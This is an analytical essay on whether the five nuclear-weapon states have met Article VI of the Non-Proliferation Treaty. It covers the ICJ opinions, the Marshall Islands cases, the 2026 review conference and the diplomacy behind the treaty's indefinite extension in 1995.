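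The negotiating history supports him. India and Egypt (then the United Arab Republic) wanted the treaty to require cuts in nuclear stocks. The other non-aligned states at the talks would not insist on this, and in 1965 the group asked only that tangible steps accompany or follow the treaty. Mexico later proposed an article in which members would pursue negotiations towards a list of specific agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union kept Mexico's phrase about good faith, dropped the list, and warned that pressing for more could cause the treaty to fail. The American negotiator Gerard Smith said the result "does not require us to achieve any disarmament agreement".

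Instead of required cuts, Washington had offered members a review of the treaty after some years, when they could complain if the arsenals were still growing. Chatham House's *Disarmament as Politics*, a British study of these negotiations, points out that review conferences can debate progress on disarmament but cannot resolve the debate.

The International Court of Justice (1996) read the clause much more strictly. The UN General Assembly had asked whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was ever lawful, and the judges split seven to seven. They then considered Article VI, although the Assembly had not asked about it, and found "an obligation to achieve a precise result", nuclear disarmament. States had to conclude the negotiations as well as pursue them. The judges agreed on this duty unanimously, according to the International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Threat or Use of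 Nuclear Weapons*, a summary of the opinion. The court included judges from all five nuclear-weapon states. Later that year, the UN General Assembly's *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (1996) underlined the finding.

Ford objects that advisory opinions do not bind anyone, and that lawyers give little weight to a court's remarks on a question it was not asked. The American judge, Stephen Schwebel, also made the second point. According to Ford's *Misinterpreting the NPT* (2011), even Daniel Joyner, an American law professor who thinks the five nuclear states are breaking the law, agreed that the Court's interpretation was deeply flawed.

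The Court's reading also has a practical problem, because no state can conclude an agreement alone. If Russia refuses to sign, it would be odd to hold China equally at fault. But the judges were right that the negotiations are meant to lead to disarmament. A government that intends to keep its nuclear weapons permanently can hardly negotiate in good faith about giving them up, so its plans matter even if Article VI only requires it to negotiate.

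Some defenders of the five nuclear states argue that nuclear disarmament depends on wider disarmament. They cite the treaty's preamble, which refers to easing international tension "in order to facilitate" the elimination of nuclear arsenals, and places that elimination under a treaty on general and complete disarmament. Ford concludes that the five need not eliminate their nuclear weapons until other countries disarm too, and that all treaty members share the work of reducing tension. American diplomats made a similar argument in 1962, saying that no nuclear power would give up its deterrent unless it was confident that potential aggressors were disarming.

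This may excuse the five from eliminating their nuclear weapons soon, but it does not excuse them from negotiating. Article VI lists nuclear disarmament and a treaty on general disarmament as separate subjects, and members must pursue talks on both. If nuclear disarmament had to wait for the general treaty, the clause would require almost nothing, since nobody is working on that treaty. Ford fairly points out to critics that Article VI also binds non-nuclear members, most of which have done little about general disarmament either.

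### The Marshall Islands cases

The United States tested 67 nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958. On 24 April 2014, the Marshall Islands filed cases at the International Court of Justice against all nine nuclear-armed states for failing to negotiate disarmament, according to *ICJ declines jurisdiction in Marshall Islands nuclear weapons cases*, a note by the law firm Fietta. It asked the Court to declare a breach and order each state to comply within a year, according to ILA Reporter's *Nuclear Disarmament Reappears at the International Court of Justice* (2017).

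Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance. The other six cases needed the consent of the accused state, and none gave it. Of the first three cases, only the British one was directly about Article VI. India and Pakistan are outside the NPT, so the Marshall Islands had to argue that both had the same duty under customary law.

The Court dismissed all three cases on 5 October 2016 without considering whether anyone had broken the law. It can rule only on a dispute that existed before the case began. It found none, because the evidence did not show that Britain knew, or must have known, that the Marshall Islands was accusing it of a breach. The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 5 October 2016* (2016) goes through the evidence:

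- At the UN in 2013, the islands' foreign minister had urged nuclear powers to "intensify efforts" on disarmament. The Court took this as encouragement, since it did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.
- At a conference in Mexico in February 2014, the islands did say that nuclear-armed states were failing to meet their legal obligations. But Britain was not there, and the statement did not specify what Britain had done wrong.
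- The two countries had voted differently on UN disarmament resolutions. The Court thought this weak evidence because such resolutions cover many points at once.

The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the Court's French president, Ronny Abraham, used his casting vote to dismiss it. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, an American disarmament group, reported that the votes on India and Pakistan were nine to seven. All five judges from the nuclear-weapon states, including Abraham, voted for dismissal. The legal scholar Alvarez-Jimenez wrote that the Court "bowed to nuclear weapons States".

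The voting pattern does not prove bias, though it looks bad. Abraham explained that he had doubted the Court's recent precedents when it set them but now felt bound by them. The dissenting vice-president, Abdulqawi Yusuf, made a better criticism. He said the majority had added a new condition for a dispute, that a state must be aware of the other side's opposition. Britain was almost certainly aware that a Pacific country thought Britain should be negotiating disarmament.

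A state that wanted to try again could have met the new condition by writing Britain a letter. In February 2017, however, Britain changed its terms for accepting the Court's jurisdiction to exclude cases about nuclear weapons unless the other four nuclear-weapon states also consent and take part. No court has ruled on whether any of the five has complied with Article VI, and none is likely to do so soon.

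### What the five promised in 2000 and 2010

The members added detail to Article VI at later review conferences, and in 2000 they agreed on thirteen practical steps. In one of these, the five nuclear-weapon states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to completely eliminate their arsenals, and the text did not make this depend on general disarmament. Other steps were to bring the 1996 nuclear test ban into force, negotiate within five years an end to the production of fissile material for weapons, and preserve the treaty that limited American and Russian missile defences.

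The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002. Negotiations on fissile material have been stalled for decades. The test ban is still not in force because the United States, China and several other countries whose ratification it needs have not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

In 2010 the members adopted a 64-point action plan, with 22 points on disarmament. The five nuclear states promised to speed up progress on the steps agreed in 2000 and to report back in 2014. The United States and Russia brought the New START arms treaty into force in 2011. No review conference since 2010 has agreed on a text that confirms or strengthens these commitments (UN Geneva, *Review of landmark nuclear treaty breaks up without consensus, raising arms race fears*).

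Joyner argues that the thirteen steps have legal weight. Under the law of treaties, a later agreement among the members about what a treaty means counts in interpreting it, and he treats the steps as such an agreement. Ford replies that nothing in the text of the steps shows that the delegates meant them that way, and that several steps are too vague for anyone to judge compliance. He adds that telling delegates their words will bind them would tend to prevent agreement at future conferences.

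Ford is probably right about the law. But on his account, the five nuclear states could agree to the steps because they did not expect them to create legal obligations. That defence is awkward to offer to countries that took the undertaking seriously.

### Warheads then and now

The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in the mid-1960s and the Soviet stockpile at nearly 40,000 in the mid-1980s, according to *Washington and Article VI in 2026*, a paper by Miller (2026) for Pugwash, an international organisation of scientists concerned with disarmament. The Soviet Union had fewer than 12,000 warheads when the treaty took effect in 1970, so its arsenal more than tripled after it promised to negotiate an early end to the arms race.

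Together the two countries had 63,632 warheads in 1985. In January 2026 they had about 8,100 that their armed forces could use, or 87 per cent fewer. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, provides the 2026 estimates, and SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) provides some of the plans in the table. The second column of figures also includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

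| State | Usable warheads | With retired ones | Plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,700 | 5,042 | Replacing its missiles, submarines and bombers |
| Russia | 4,400 | 5,420 | Replacing Soviet-era forces, with long delays |
| China | 620 | 620 | Growing fastest; could pass 1,000 by 2030 |
| France | 290 | 370 | President ordered an increase in March 2026 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 | Raised its ceiling from 225 to 260 in 2021 |

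The world's total number of warheads is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads they had already retired. The number of usable warheads in all nine nuclear-armed states rose by about 130 in a year, to 9,745, partly because SIPRI revised its estimate for Russia. China had about 320 warheads in January 2020 by SIPRI's count, so its arsenal has nearly doubled in six years. If China had 1,000 warheads, it would still have about a quarter as many as the United States and Russia each have.

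Britain is a small but clear case of a government breaking a promise to reduce its arsenal. In 2010 it said it would cut its stockpile to no more than 180 warheads. Kristensen and Korda think the stockpile stayed at about 225, and the ceiling is now higher than before. Britain and France have also stopped publishing the size of their arsenals, which will make any future promise harder to check.

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia offered to keep to the limits for another year, but the United States had not reciprocated by the time BASIC published its commentary. For the first time since 1972, no agreement limits the two largest arsenals. The Trump administration called this "the end of US unilateral restraint", although the treaty had limited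 both countries.

### Whether large cuts count as compliance

According to Miller, American governments have usually defended their record under Article VI by arguing that they were negotiating with Moscow, that the resulting treaties restrained both sides, and that the number of warheads was falling. In 2003 the Bush administration told other treaty members that this was "a solid record of achievement". Ford wrote in 2007 that anyone who had predicted such progress twenty years earlier might have seemed mad.

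The defence was a good one from the late 1980s to 2010, when the two countries destroyed tens of thousands of warheads and treaties with inspections covered many of the missiles that carried them. Critics reply that thousands of warheads remain and that none of the five states has shown any real wish to give up its last ones.

Miller thinks none of the three arguments works any longer. Washington and Moscow have held no formal negotiations on nuclear arms since they concluded New START in 2010, and nearly all the treaties have ended. The American stockpile has stayed about the same size for a decade and is now more likely to grow than shrink. The United States is spending nearly two trillion dollars on new weapons and factories, which it expects to rely on for much of this century.

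Even Ford's narrow reading does not help the five much at present. If Article VI is about negotiating, past cuts cannot make up for a lack of negotiations today. Britain, France and China have never negotiated limits on the size of their own arsenals, though Britain and France cut theirs unilaterally after the Cold War.

The five answer that they are willing to talk. The United States proposes talks among all five, and Britain and France support this. China replies that the United States, which it says has the largest arsenal, is trying to shift responsibility. China is right that the arsenals are unequal, but Russia has more warheads than the United States. China and Russia want the United States to negotiate a successor to New START with Russia first. Each government can therefore point to an offer that a rival has turned down, but an offer is weak evidence of good faith when the government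 making it expects a refusal.

### The 2026 review conference

Members met in New York on 27 April 2026, during a fragile ceasefire between the United States and Iran. The conference president, Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, circulated a first draft of the final document at the start of the second week to leave time for bargaining.

The draft shrank from 13 pages to eight. The five nuclear-weapon states disagreed about much else, but according to the Arms Control Association they worked together to remove commitments to specific action. A comparison by the United Nations shows that the later text no longer contained:

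- references to the urgency of disarmament
- criticism of countries that modernise or expand their arsenals
- language on no first use of nuclear weapons
- a reference to a successor to New START
- moratoriums on producing fissile material for weapons
- a reference to keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons

Rauf, a former IAEA official who compared the last drafts line by line, reports that Russia alone had opposed earlier language on AI in nuclear command. Russia also wanted "ultimate and complete elimination" of arsenals instead of "total elimination". By his account, the last drafts only "recalled" the commitments of 1995, 2000 and 2010, while earlier drafts had reaffirmed them.

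The non-nuclear states won one argument, over the test ban treaty. The United States tried to remove support for the treaty, but most members resisted, and the final draft still called on the nuclear-weapon states to ratify it. However, Rauf says that a sentence recognising a norm against testing was dropped.

Article VI requires negotiations on disarmament, but the final draft called only for "constructive dialogue" that "could facilitate future arms control discussions". In the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026), the group's director, Daryl Kimball, accuses the five nuclear states of using "aggressive diplomatic intimidation tactics" to get this result.

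The conference then failed over a dispute about Iran. Earlier drafts had discussed both Iran's breaches of its safeguards agreement and the attacks on its nuclear facilities. The final draft replaced all this with one paragraph barring Iran from ever seeking, developing or acquiring nuclear weapons, which was still in brackets because members had not agreed on it. Article II already forbids this to every non-nuclear member, including Iran. Iran objected to being singled out and to the removal of the language condemning the American and Israeli attacks. The United States refused to drop the sentence about Iran.

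Viet had meanwhile cut a paragraph on North Korea, apparently because Russia objected, and the cut angered Japan and South Korea. The last draft therefore left out North Korea, which has about 60 nuclear weapons, but named Iran, which has none. Viet also cut a paragraph on safety at the Ukrainian nuclear power plant that Russia occupies.

On 22 May Viet told the conference that there was no consensus and did not put the draft forward for adoption, so no country had to formally block it, as the United States had done in 2015 and Russia in 2022. The American delegation then tried to have the paragraphs on improving future reviews adopted separately. Japan agreed, but Russia, China and Iran blocked the move, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). China argued that members could not pick out one part of a package.

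The United States accused Iran of holding the other members "hostage". Iran answered that the United States, Britain and France were in "manifest violation" of their obligations because they refused to give up their arsenals. It did not mention Russia or China in that charge. Russia said many delegations had come only to settle political scores. The New Agenda Coalition, which includes Brazil, Egypt and South Africa, said it had expected more flexibility from the nuclear-weapon states. Mexico complained that nobody had genuinely tried to combine the priorities of all members.

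Chatham House thinks the dispute between Iran and the United States caused the collapse, which is probably right, though it adds that another dispute might have done so otherwise. But the American delegation said it had been ready to accept the final draft, and Russia regretted that Viet had not offered it for adoption. Both could take these positions partly because the draft no longer required much of them. An agreement on 22 May would have been a diplomatic success, but it would have brought disarmament hardly any closer.

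International tension does not fully explain the result either. Chatham House notes that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to reach agreement at the 1985 review conference, even though nuclear arsenals were near their peak and Israel had recently bombed a safeguarded reactor in Iraq.

### A broken law or a broken promise

The claim that the five have broken the law is plausible but hard to prove. It is weakest for the United States and Russia in the years when they were negotiating and making deep cuts. It is much stronger today, when none of the five is negotiating about its arsenal and all of them have resisted a text calling for such negotiations. Removing words from a draft does not itself breach Article VI, but it is good evidence of a government's intentions. A court might still rule in the five states' favor, because each can blame the others for the lack of talks.

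Joyner suggests that the breach is serious enough to let non-nuclear members suspend the treaty in relation to the five nuclear states. Ford warns that this would give everyone permission to build a bomb. One can accept that the five are in breach without concluding that other members may build a bomb, because non-nuclear members also made their promises to one another.

Ford would say that the five have broken neither a law nor a promise. In his 2011 talk he argued that treaties often contain "feel-good palliatives", which let the losing side of a negotiation keep some dignity, and that lawyers should not mistake these for obligations. This is a reasonable account of how Article VI came about. In an otherwise critical review of Joyner's book, the Arms Control Association agrees with him that the nuclear powers' first drafts dealt only with non-proliferation, and that the disarmament clause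 was added when non-nuclear states joined the talks. In 1968 India saw how weak the clause was and refused to sign. If nothing more had happened, the other members could fairly complain that the treaty was unequal, but they would have less reason to say that the five had deceived them.

The undertaking of 2000 makes the complaint about a broken promise the strongest of the three. The five nuclear states made it themselves, 32 years after the treaty, and they promised to eliminate their arsenals, not only to hold talks. It is still a promise even if no court can enforce it. But it has no deadline, so the five can say that they have not broken it and will keep it later. That they will keep it later is hard to believe when they are now buying weapons to last for most of the century.

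## The promises behind the 1995 extension of the treaty

In May 1995, five years before the nuclear-weapon states promised to eliminate their arsenals, the other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed to make it permanent, giving up the chance to let it expire. In return they received promises about nuclear testing, bomb material, disarmament and the Middle East, few of which have been fully kept.

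### The choice before the members

When diplomats negotiated the treaty in the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union wanted it to last indefinitely. Italy and Switzerland objected because they did not want to be bound forever if the nuclear powers did not disarm. As a compromise, the treaty would run for 25 years, and its members would then decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for "an additional fixed period or periods". Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland (2025), in *A subtle call to greatness*, explain that this compromise was meant to give non-nuclear states some leverage.

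That wording left room for several arrangements. Shortly before the conference, the South African diplomat Peter Goosen drew up a chart of five, which his colleague du Preez (2026), in *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference*, describes:

- an indefinite extension
- one fixed period, after which the treaty would end
- successive periods, each starting automatically unless members decided otherwise
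- successive periods, each starting only if members voted for it
- successive periods that depended on conditions such as progress on disarmament

The United States, its allies and Russia wanted an indefinite extension. Indonesia proposed successive 25-year periods, Nigeria wanted a single fixed period, and Venezuela suggested five years.

A majority of all members, about 90 states, could decide the extension, so a state that did not attend counted against it. Only 84 of the 140 members had attended the 1990 review conference, so the United States worked to raise attendance. It got the meeting moved from Geneva to New York, where more small states have diplomats, and encouraged Pacific microstates to join the treaty in time to vote. The US Department of Energy, which builds America's nuclear weapons, paid to fly in a representative of Palau. In the end, 174 states took part.

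### American lobbying

Much of what is known about the bargaining comes from a 2018 meeting in Rotterdam, where eight diplomats and advisers from the conference compared their memories. Onderco and Nuti published the transcript in *Extending the NPT?* (2020).

One of the eight was Thomas Graham, who ran the American campaign. He made seven trips to Egypt alone. He also carried a letter from President Bill Clinton to Indonesia, offering American support for a nuclear-weapon-free zone in Southeast Asia, an idea the US Navy had long disliked. Indonesian officials would not let him deliver it to President Suharto in person.

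Some of the pressure targeted individuals. Miguel Marín Bosch, Mexico's ambassador, led the non-aligned supporters of disarmament. Graham recalled that Clinton asked Mexico's president to get rid of him and that the president agreed, without saying when. Marín Bosch later became consul general in Barcelona. Mexico could not easily refuse such requests because an American aid package had just saved its economy from collapse.

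The White House also wanted Venezuela to remove its ambassador, Adolfo Taylhardat. Craig and colleagues write that he resigned in protest when his government changed sides, while Graham recalled that the White House had him removed. In both accounts, Venezuela gave way. By then 32 of the 33 Latin American states supported the American position. Graham admitted that Taylhardat was no threat to the result, but said that "33 to 0 is a better number."

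### South Africa's proposal

Western governments had planned in detail how to win a vote, but they had not worked out together what to offer the countries that would lose it. South Africa, which had given up its own nuclear weapons, came up with the offer. Nelson Mandela's new government was highly respected by developing countries.

On 1 and 2 April 1995 the deputy president, Thabo Mbeki, met ministers and officials in Pretoria. According to du Preez, who was there, the foreign minister, Alfred Nzo, preferred a limited extension. Nzo's adviser, Abdul Minty, wanted a single fixed period, in line with the Non-Aligned Movement. Mbeki thought the treaty too important to put at risk, and proposed an indefinite extension together with a set of principles that would have moral weight. Goosen and du Preez wrote the principles overnight.

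Nzo presented the plan in New York on 19 April. He said members could use the principles at every review conference as a "yardstick" for progress on disarmament. Other non-aligned countries criticised South Africa at a summit in Indonesia the following week, but they could not form a common position against the extension without it.

The conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, had himself favoured successive 25-year periods. He asked South Africa for a draft, and about 25 delegations revised it through 11 versions in private, so most members had no say in the wording.

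Accounts differ on whether South Africa acted freely. Clinton and Colin Powell, the recently retired head of the US armed forces, had both written to Mandela in February. Craig and colleagues suggest that South Africa needed American investment too badly to oppose Washington. Du Preez, who handled the letters at the foreign ministry, says they had no direct influence on the decision. He is defending work he took part in, but his account of Mbeki overruling the foreign minister is detailed and unflattering to the ministry's leaders. A Canadian diplomat, Sven Jurschewsky, also claimed some credit, saying that he and Goosen had discussed similar ideas in England the year before.

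### Why the sponsors wanted no vote

On 5 May Canada submitted a resolution to extend the treaty indefinitely. It had 104 sponsors, more than the majority required, so they could have called a vote without offering anything more.

One reason to avoid a vote on indefinite extension was that a narrow win would have damaged the treaty. It would have permanently bound members such as Indonesia, Egypt and Iran to a decision they had formally opposed. South Africa argued from the start that extension by a simple majority would weaken the treaty.

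The majority was also less certain than it looked. Du Preez says that many non-aligned delegates had signed Canada's list, which was not public, without instructions from their capitals. Two campaign groups reviewed the speeches and counted between 63 and 73 states in favour of an unconditional indefinite extension, and about 92 that preferred something else or were undecided. Members had also not agreed whether the ballot would be secret.

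Many sponsors had signed because they expected the principles to be part of the deal. In Rotterdam, Michal Onderco, who co-edited the transcript, asked why the sponsors had not dropped the concessions at that point. Jurschewsky said that they could not have had the extension without them. When Michael Weston, the British ambassador in 1995, remarked that they had the signatures, Jurschewsky joked that the signatures were worth nothing on their own.

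Dhanapala found wording that let opponents stay silent. The decision says that "a majority exists" for indefinite extension and that the treaty shall therefore continue indefinitely. A country could accept this as a fact without supporting the extension. Egypt refused to let anyone call the decision a consensus and insisted on the phrase "without a vote". According to Graham, Dhanapala asked for objections and brought down the gavel almost at once. Eleven countries then spoke against the decision and eleven for it.

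### Egypt's demand over Israel

Israel has nuclear weapons, although it neither confirms nor denies this, and it has never joined the treaty. Egypt joined in 1981, and its talks with Israel before the 1995 conference failed. Nabil Fahmy, who was an adviser to Egypt's foreign minister at the time, said that the major powers promised to do their best to bring Israel in, but never in writing.

Israeli diplomats told Graham that Israel would consider joining the treaty if it were not worried about nuclear weapons in Iraq and Iran. In public, Israel has long argued that its neighbours must recognise it and make peace before there can be a weapon-free zone. Arab governments reply that Israel's arsenal makes peace harder.

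Egypt knew that it could not stop the extension. But the sponsors wanted to avoid a vote, and any member could thwart that by asking for one. Fahmy told the Americans that members would vote either on both the extension and a resolution about the Middle East, or on neither.

The two sides argued in the basement of the United Nations until the evening before the decision. The United States would not support a text that named Israel, and Egypt would not sponsor one that left it out. Djibouti, Oman and the United Arab Emirates, which were also outside the treaty, did not want to be listed with Israel. The final text named no country. The United States, Britain and Russia sponsored it instead of Egypt, in their role as the three states that keep the treaty's official documents. Weston agreed to the text for Britain by telephone from a dinner, without reading it.

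### Four texts, linked but not conditional

On 11 May the members adopted three decisions and a resolution, whose text appears in the documents of the 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference (1995):

- **A stronger review process.** Members would meet to prepare in each of the three years before a review conference, and the conferences would "look forward as well as back".
- **Principles and Objectives.** These included a test-ban treaty by 1996, early talks on a treaty to end the production of bomb material, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear weapons.
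- **Indefinite extension.**
- **The Middle East resolution.** It urged every state in the region to join the treaty, and called for practical steps towards a zone free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

The extension decision "emphasizes" the two decisions on reviews and principles but does not depend on them. *The NPT in 1995* (Kimball and Rydell, 2020) describes the four texts as a package that Indonesia, South Africa and others insisted on keeping together.

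American and Russian diplomats could accept almost any principle as long as it was not a condition for extending the treaty. If the extension had depended on a test-ban treaty by 1996, for instance, a few months' delay in the talks could have ended the non-proliferation system. Harald Müller, who was on the German delegation, added that conditions would have changed the substance of the treaty, so parliaments might have had to ratify it again. Nobody could say what would happen if one state broke a condition and the rest did not.

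The Americans wanted to avoid even the appearance of a condition. Müller recalled that a late draft listed the three decisions in a single sentence. An American lawyer worried that countries might later read this as making one decision depend on another, but she did not want to start a debate by saying so. She asked the German ambassador to propose putting each decision on its own line, as if this were only a layout change, and the conference accepted it.

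The exchange was one-sided. The extension took effect immediately and would stand even if the promises were broken, while the promises depended on what governments later chose to do. A member that felt cheated could complain, but it could take back its side of the bargain only by leaving the treaty.

### The test ban and the fissile-material treaty

Negotiators finished the test-ban treaty on time. India blocked it in the Conference on Disarmament, so Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it in September 1996. The treaty forbids all nuclear explosions and sets up a worldwide network of sensors to detect them.

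The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has still not entered into force, because 44 named states must ratify it first and nine of those ratifications are missing. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified it, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed it. Russia ratified it but later withdrew its ratification.

The principles also asked the five nuclear-weapon states to show "utmost restraint" on testing until a test-ban treaty took effect. China tested a bomb three days after the conference closed. France announced in June 1995 that it would resume testing, and exploded six devices in the Pacific by the following January. Both countries then stopped testing and signed the test-ban treaty. In March 2026 du Preez warned that several states might start testing again. At that point, only North Korea had openly tested a nuclear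 weapon this century.

The five have come closest to keeping their promise of a test ban, and they gave up fairly little by making it. Craig and colleagues point out that by the mid-1990s the major nuclear powers had all the test data they needed for the foreseeable future. A test ban would therefore mostly hinder newcomers, although it also makes it harder for the five to develop new kinds of warhead.

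The second treaty would end the production of fissile material for weapons. Members promised the "immediate commencement and early conclusion" of talks, but more than thirty years later the negotiations have not begun. The Conference on Disarmament set up a committee in 1998, but the committee met for only a few weeks and did no real drafting. Pakistan has been the main obstacle since 2009 because it fears that the treaty would preserve India's lead. The United States, Russia, Britain and France say they no longer make such material for weapons, but they already have far more than they need.

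It is hard to blame only the five nuclear powers for this. Pakistan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and never made the promise. But the treaty's members had chosen to rely on a conference in which any state can block progress, and the nuclear powers never moved the talks elsewhere, although Australia had done so with the test ban.

### Disarmament and the smaller promises

The United States and Russia made systematic cuts until about 2010, but negotiations have since stopped and the number of usable warheads is rising.

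Members made progress on regional nuclear-weapon-free zones. Southeast Asian states signed a treaty for one in December 1995, African states in 1996, and Central Asian states in 2006. These treaties mostly restricted states that had no nuclear weapons anyway. The five recognized nuclear-weapon states were slower to act. For more than 25 years, none of them signed the Southeast Asian treaty's protocol, which would have bound them not to threaten countries in the zone with nuclear weapons.

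The principles also said that non-nuclear states should buy nuclear material and equipment only if they accepted safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. When suppliers made an exception for India in 2008, they broke both their own export guidelines and a rule they had endorsed in 1995 as part of the deal to make the treaty permanent. Another paragraph said that attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities endanger safety and raise serious legal concerns. Iran could have cited it after the American and Israeli strikes.

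Members hold the extra preparatory meetings added by the new review process, and in 2000 and 2010 they agreed detailed plans for disarmament. But they have failed to agree at every review conference since 2010. Graham said that the conferences "did not function well" before 1995 or afterwards, and he blamed national policies and the need for everyone to agree.

### The Middle East zone

Little happened on the zone for 15 years. At the 2010 review conference, Egypt demanded a conference to negotiate the zone, but the United States would accept only one to discuss it. Graham, who had left government, visited Cairo and told the Egyptians that Washington had never offered more, and Egypt accepted. Members agreed that the UN secretary-general and the resolution's three sponsors would convene the conference in 2012, with all states of the region attending.

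The organisers appointed a Finnish diplomat, Jaakko Laajava, to prepare the conference. But in November 2012 the United States announced that the conference would not take place, citing conditions in the region and the lack of agreement on its terms. Egypt walked out of a treaty meeting the next spring in protest. Israel attended informal talks with Arab states in Switzerland in 2013 and 2014. Israel wanted the agenda to cover broader regional security, while Arab states wanted to concentrate on the zone. The two sides never agreed on an agenda.

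At the 2015 review conference, Arab states pressed for a firm date for a separate conference on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and the draft final document set a deadline of March 2016. The United States, Britain and Canada rejected the draft, partly because the Middle East conference could have gone ahead without Israel's consent. The review conference ended without agreement as a result.

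Arab states then took the matter to the General Assembly, where no country has a veto. The Assembly asked the secretary-general to convene a conference on the zone every year until the participants finish a treaty. The conference first met in November 2019 and has held several sessions since. Arab states and Iran attend, but Israel and the United States have stayed away. The delegates have discussed what a treaty should contain but have not produced one. If Israel did not join, the treaty would not restrict the region's only nuclear arsenal.

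Müller thought the 1995 resolution nevertheless looked like a victory for Egypt, because the Middle East had never dominated a review conference before. He observed that the conferences that dealt with the resolution (2000 and 2010) succeeded, while those that did not (2005 and 2015) failed. Fahmy was less satisfied. He said his delegation had held "a bad hand" and gained something, but had not brought the zone or Israel's membership much closer.

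Egypt's anger is understandable, but the promise of a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction was hard to keep from the start. The United States could promise to try to persuade Israel, but it could not commit Israel to an agreement. Criticism of the United States is much easier to justify over its cancellation of a 2012 meeting on the zone than over its failure to establish one.

### Whether members gave up their leverage

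Marín Bosch said the world had "squandered a unique opportunity" to advance disarmament. He complained that non-nuclear states had given up their only leverage for promises nobody could enforce. Switzerland, for example, told the conference that it expected the test-ban and fissile-material treaties to be in force by 2000, and the five nuclear-weapon states to have agreed a timetable for cuts. None of this has happened, and Switzerland can no longer threaten to withhold its consent to an extension.

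The Rotterdam transcript gives some support to the view that the non-nuclear members accepted too little in return for the extension. Graham said that his November 1994 memorandum on what the United States would have to concede went a little further than the final principles. He thought the United States could probably have accepted a legally binding promise not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members. Many of those members had wanted such a promise for decades, but they did not get it.

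They might not have got it by bargaining harder either. The five nuclear-weapon states had tried to agree on a common promise before the conference, but China insisted on its own policy of never using nuclear weapons first. Grigory Berdennikov, a former Russian deputy foreign minister, said it would have been "just foolish" for the other four to bind themselves and leave China free.

It is also unclear how much leverage an expiry date would have provided. A country that threatened to let the treaty lapse would also be threatening to release its own neighbours from their promises. The United States could also reply, as Graham had argued since 1989, that the treaty would continue if members could not agree.

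Berdennikov believed that a 25-year extension would have been a disaster, because members could not have renewed the treaty in the political climate of 2020. Du Preez likewise doubts that they could have agreed on another period at the 2022 review conference. This argument is strong against a single fixed period but weaker against successive periods, because Article X allowed a majority to decide on extension. The 2022 conference failed because Russia rejected a final document that needed everyone's agreement, but Russia alone could not have blocked a renewal.

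If each new period had started automatically unless a majority objected, even a deadlocked conference would have left the treaty in place. Members would have had a fixed occasion every 25 years to demand progress, at little risk to themselves. But the five nuclear-weapon states would have had little to fear, since most members would never vote to end a treaty that protected them. Anyone who wanted a permanent norm against superintelligence would also have to choose between a threat that is unlikely to end the norm and one that puts effective pressure on others to act.

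### Whether American power decided the result

Craig and colleagues put less weight on the members' bargaining mistakes and more on the collapse of the Soviet Union. During the Cold War, non-aligned countries could resist one superpower by moving closer to the other. By 1995 they no longer had that option. The United States also had a stronger motive to secure the extension, because nuclear weapons had become the main way for a hostile state to resist its conventional forces. Craig and colleagues argue that American dominance allowed the United States to entrench an arrangement that many countries considered unjust, and that the concessions mainly helped the losers save face.

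Graham's remarks about Mexico and Venezuela fit this well, as do the size and rank of the American delegation. It grew from 25 people in 1985 to 58 in 1995, when Vice President Al Gore was its formal head. An American official told a reporter that the campaign had "helped to kill" the Non-Aligned Movement.

Other parts of the oral history fit less well. When Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, did not take a call from Gore, Clinton sent him a letter. Fahmy said that Cairo told its delegation to carry on, and Egypt got a resolution that Washington had not planned to give it. The principles came from South Africa. Indonesia persuaded the United States to let the yearly preparatory meetings discuss the substance of the principles as well as procedure, after its ambassador asked Graham to "give us a crumb". In his introduction to the transcript, Onderco concludes that the great powers made significant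 concessions to regional powers and did not get their way by force alone.

Onderco is right that smaller states shaped the texts, but Craig and colleagues are also right that those texts gave the United States what it wanted most, an extension without conditions, and required little of it in return. Craig and colleagues overstate their case, however, when they say that Washington rejected a firmer commitment to disarm. Graham's recollection suggests that Washington would have accepted somewhat stronger promises, as long as breaking them could not end the treaty.

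The transcript also leaves out most of the losing side. Of the eight veterans, only Fahmy and Minty came from developing countries, and nobody from Mexico, Venezuela, Indonesia or Nigeria was there to describe the pressure. All eight were recalling events from 23 years earlier. Graham and Fahmy, who had sat in the same basement room, disagreed about some of what happened there.

### What permanence gave the other members

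Defenders of the 1995 decision reply that it also protected the states that made it, because their neighbours' promises not to build nuclear weapons became permanent along with their own. Berdennikov pointed out that without the treaty the whole system of inspections would have disappeared. A known end date could have caused trouble before it arrived, since a government that expects its rival to be free to build nuclear weapons in ten years has reason to start preparing now.

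South Africa made this argument in its speech. Nzo accepted that the treaty was unequal but said its inequities should not be allowed to undermine the security it provides. Graham recalled that at a briefing for African ambassadors before the conference, a Nigerian adviser read out a statement that every country should have a chance to own nuclear weapons for a few years, to see if it liked them. Afterwards, about 20 ambassadors asked Graham how to sign up for the indefinite extension. This is Graham's account and may be exaggerated, but the ambassadors' worry about who might get the bomb next was reasonable.

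Fahmy disliked the extension and called the treaty discriminatory, but even he said the world would be worse without it. He added that this was too low a standard, because the treaty was meant to reduce the number of nuclear states, not just keep it from growing.

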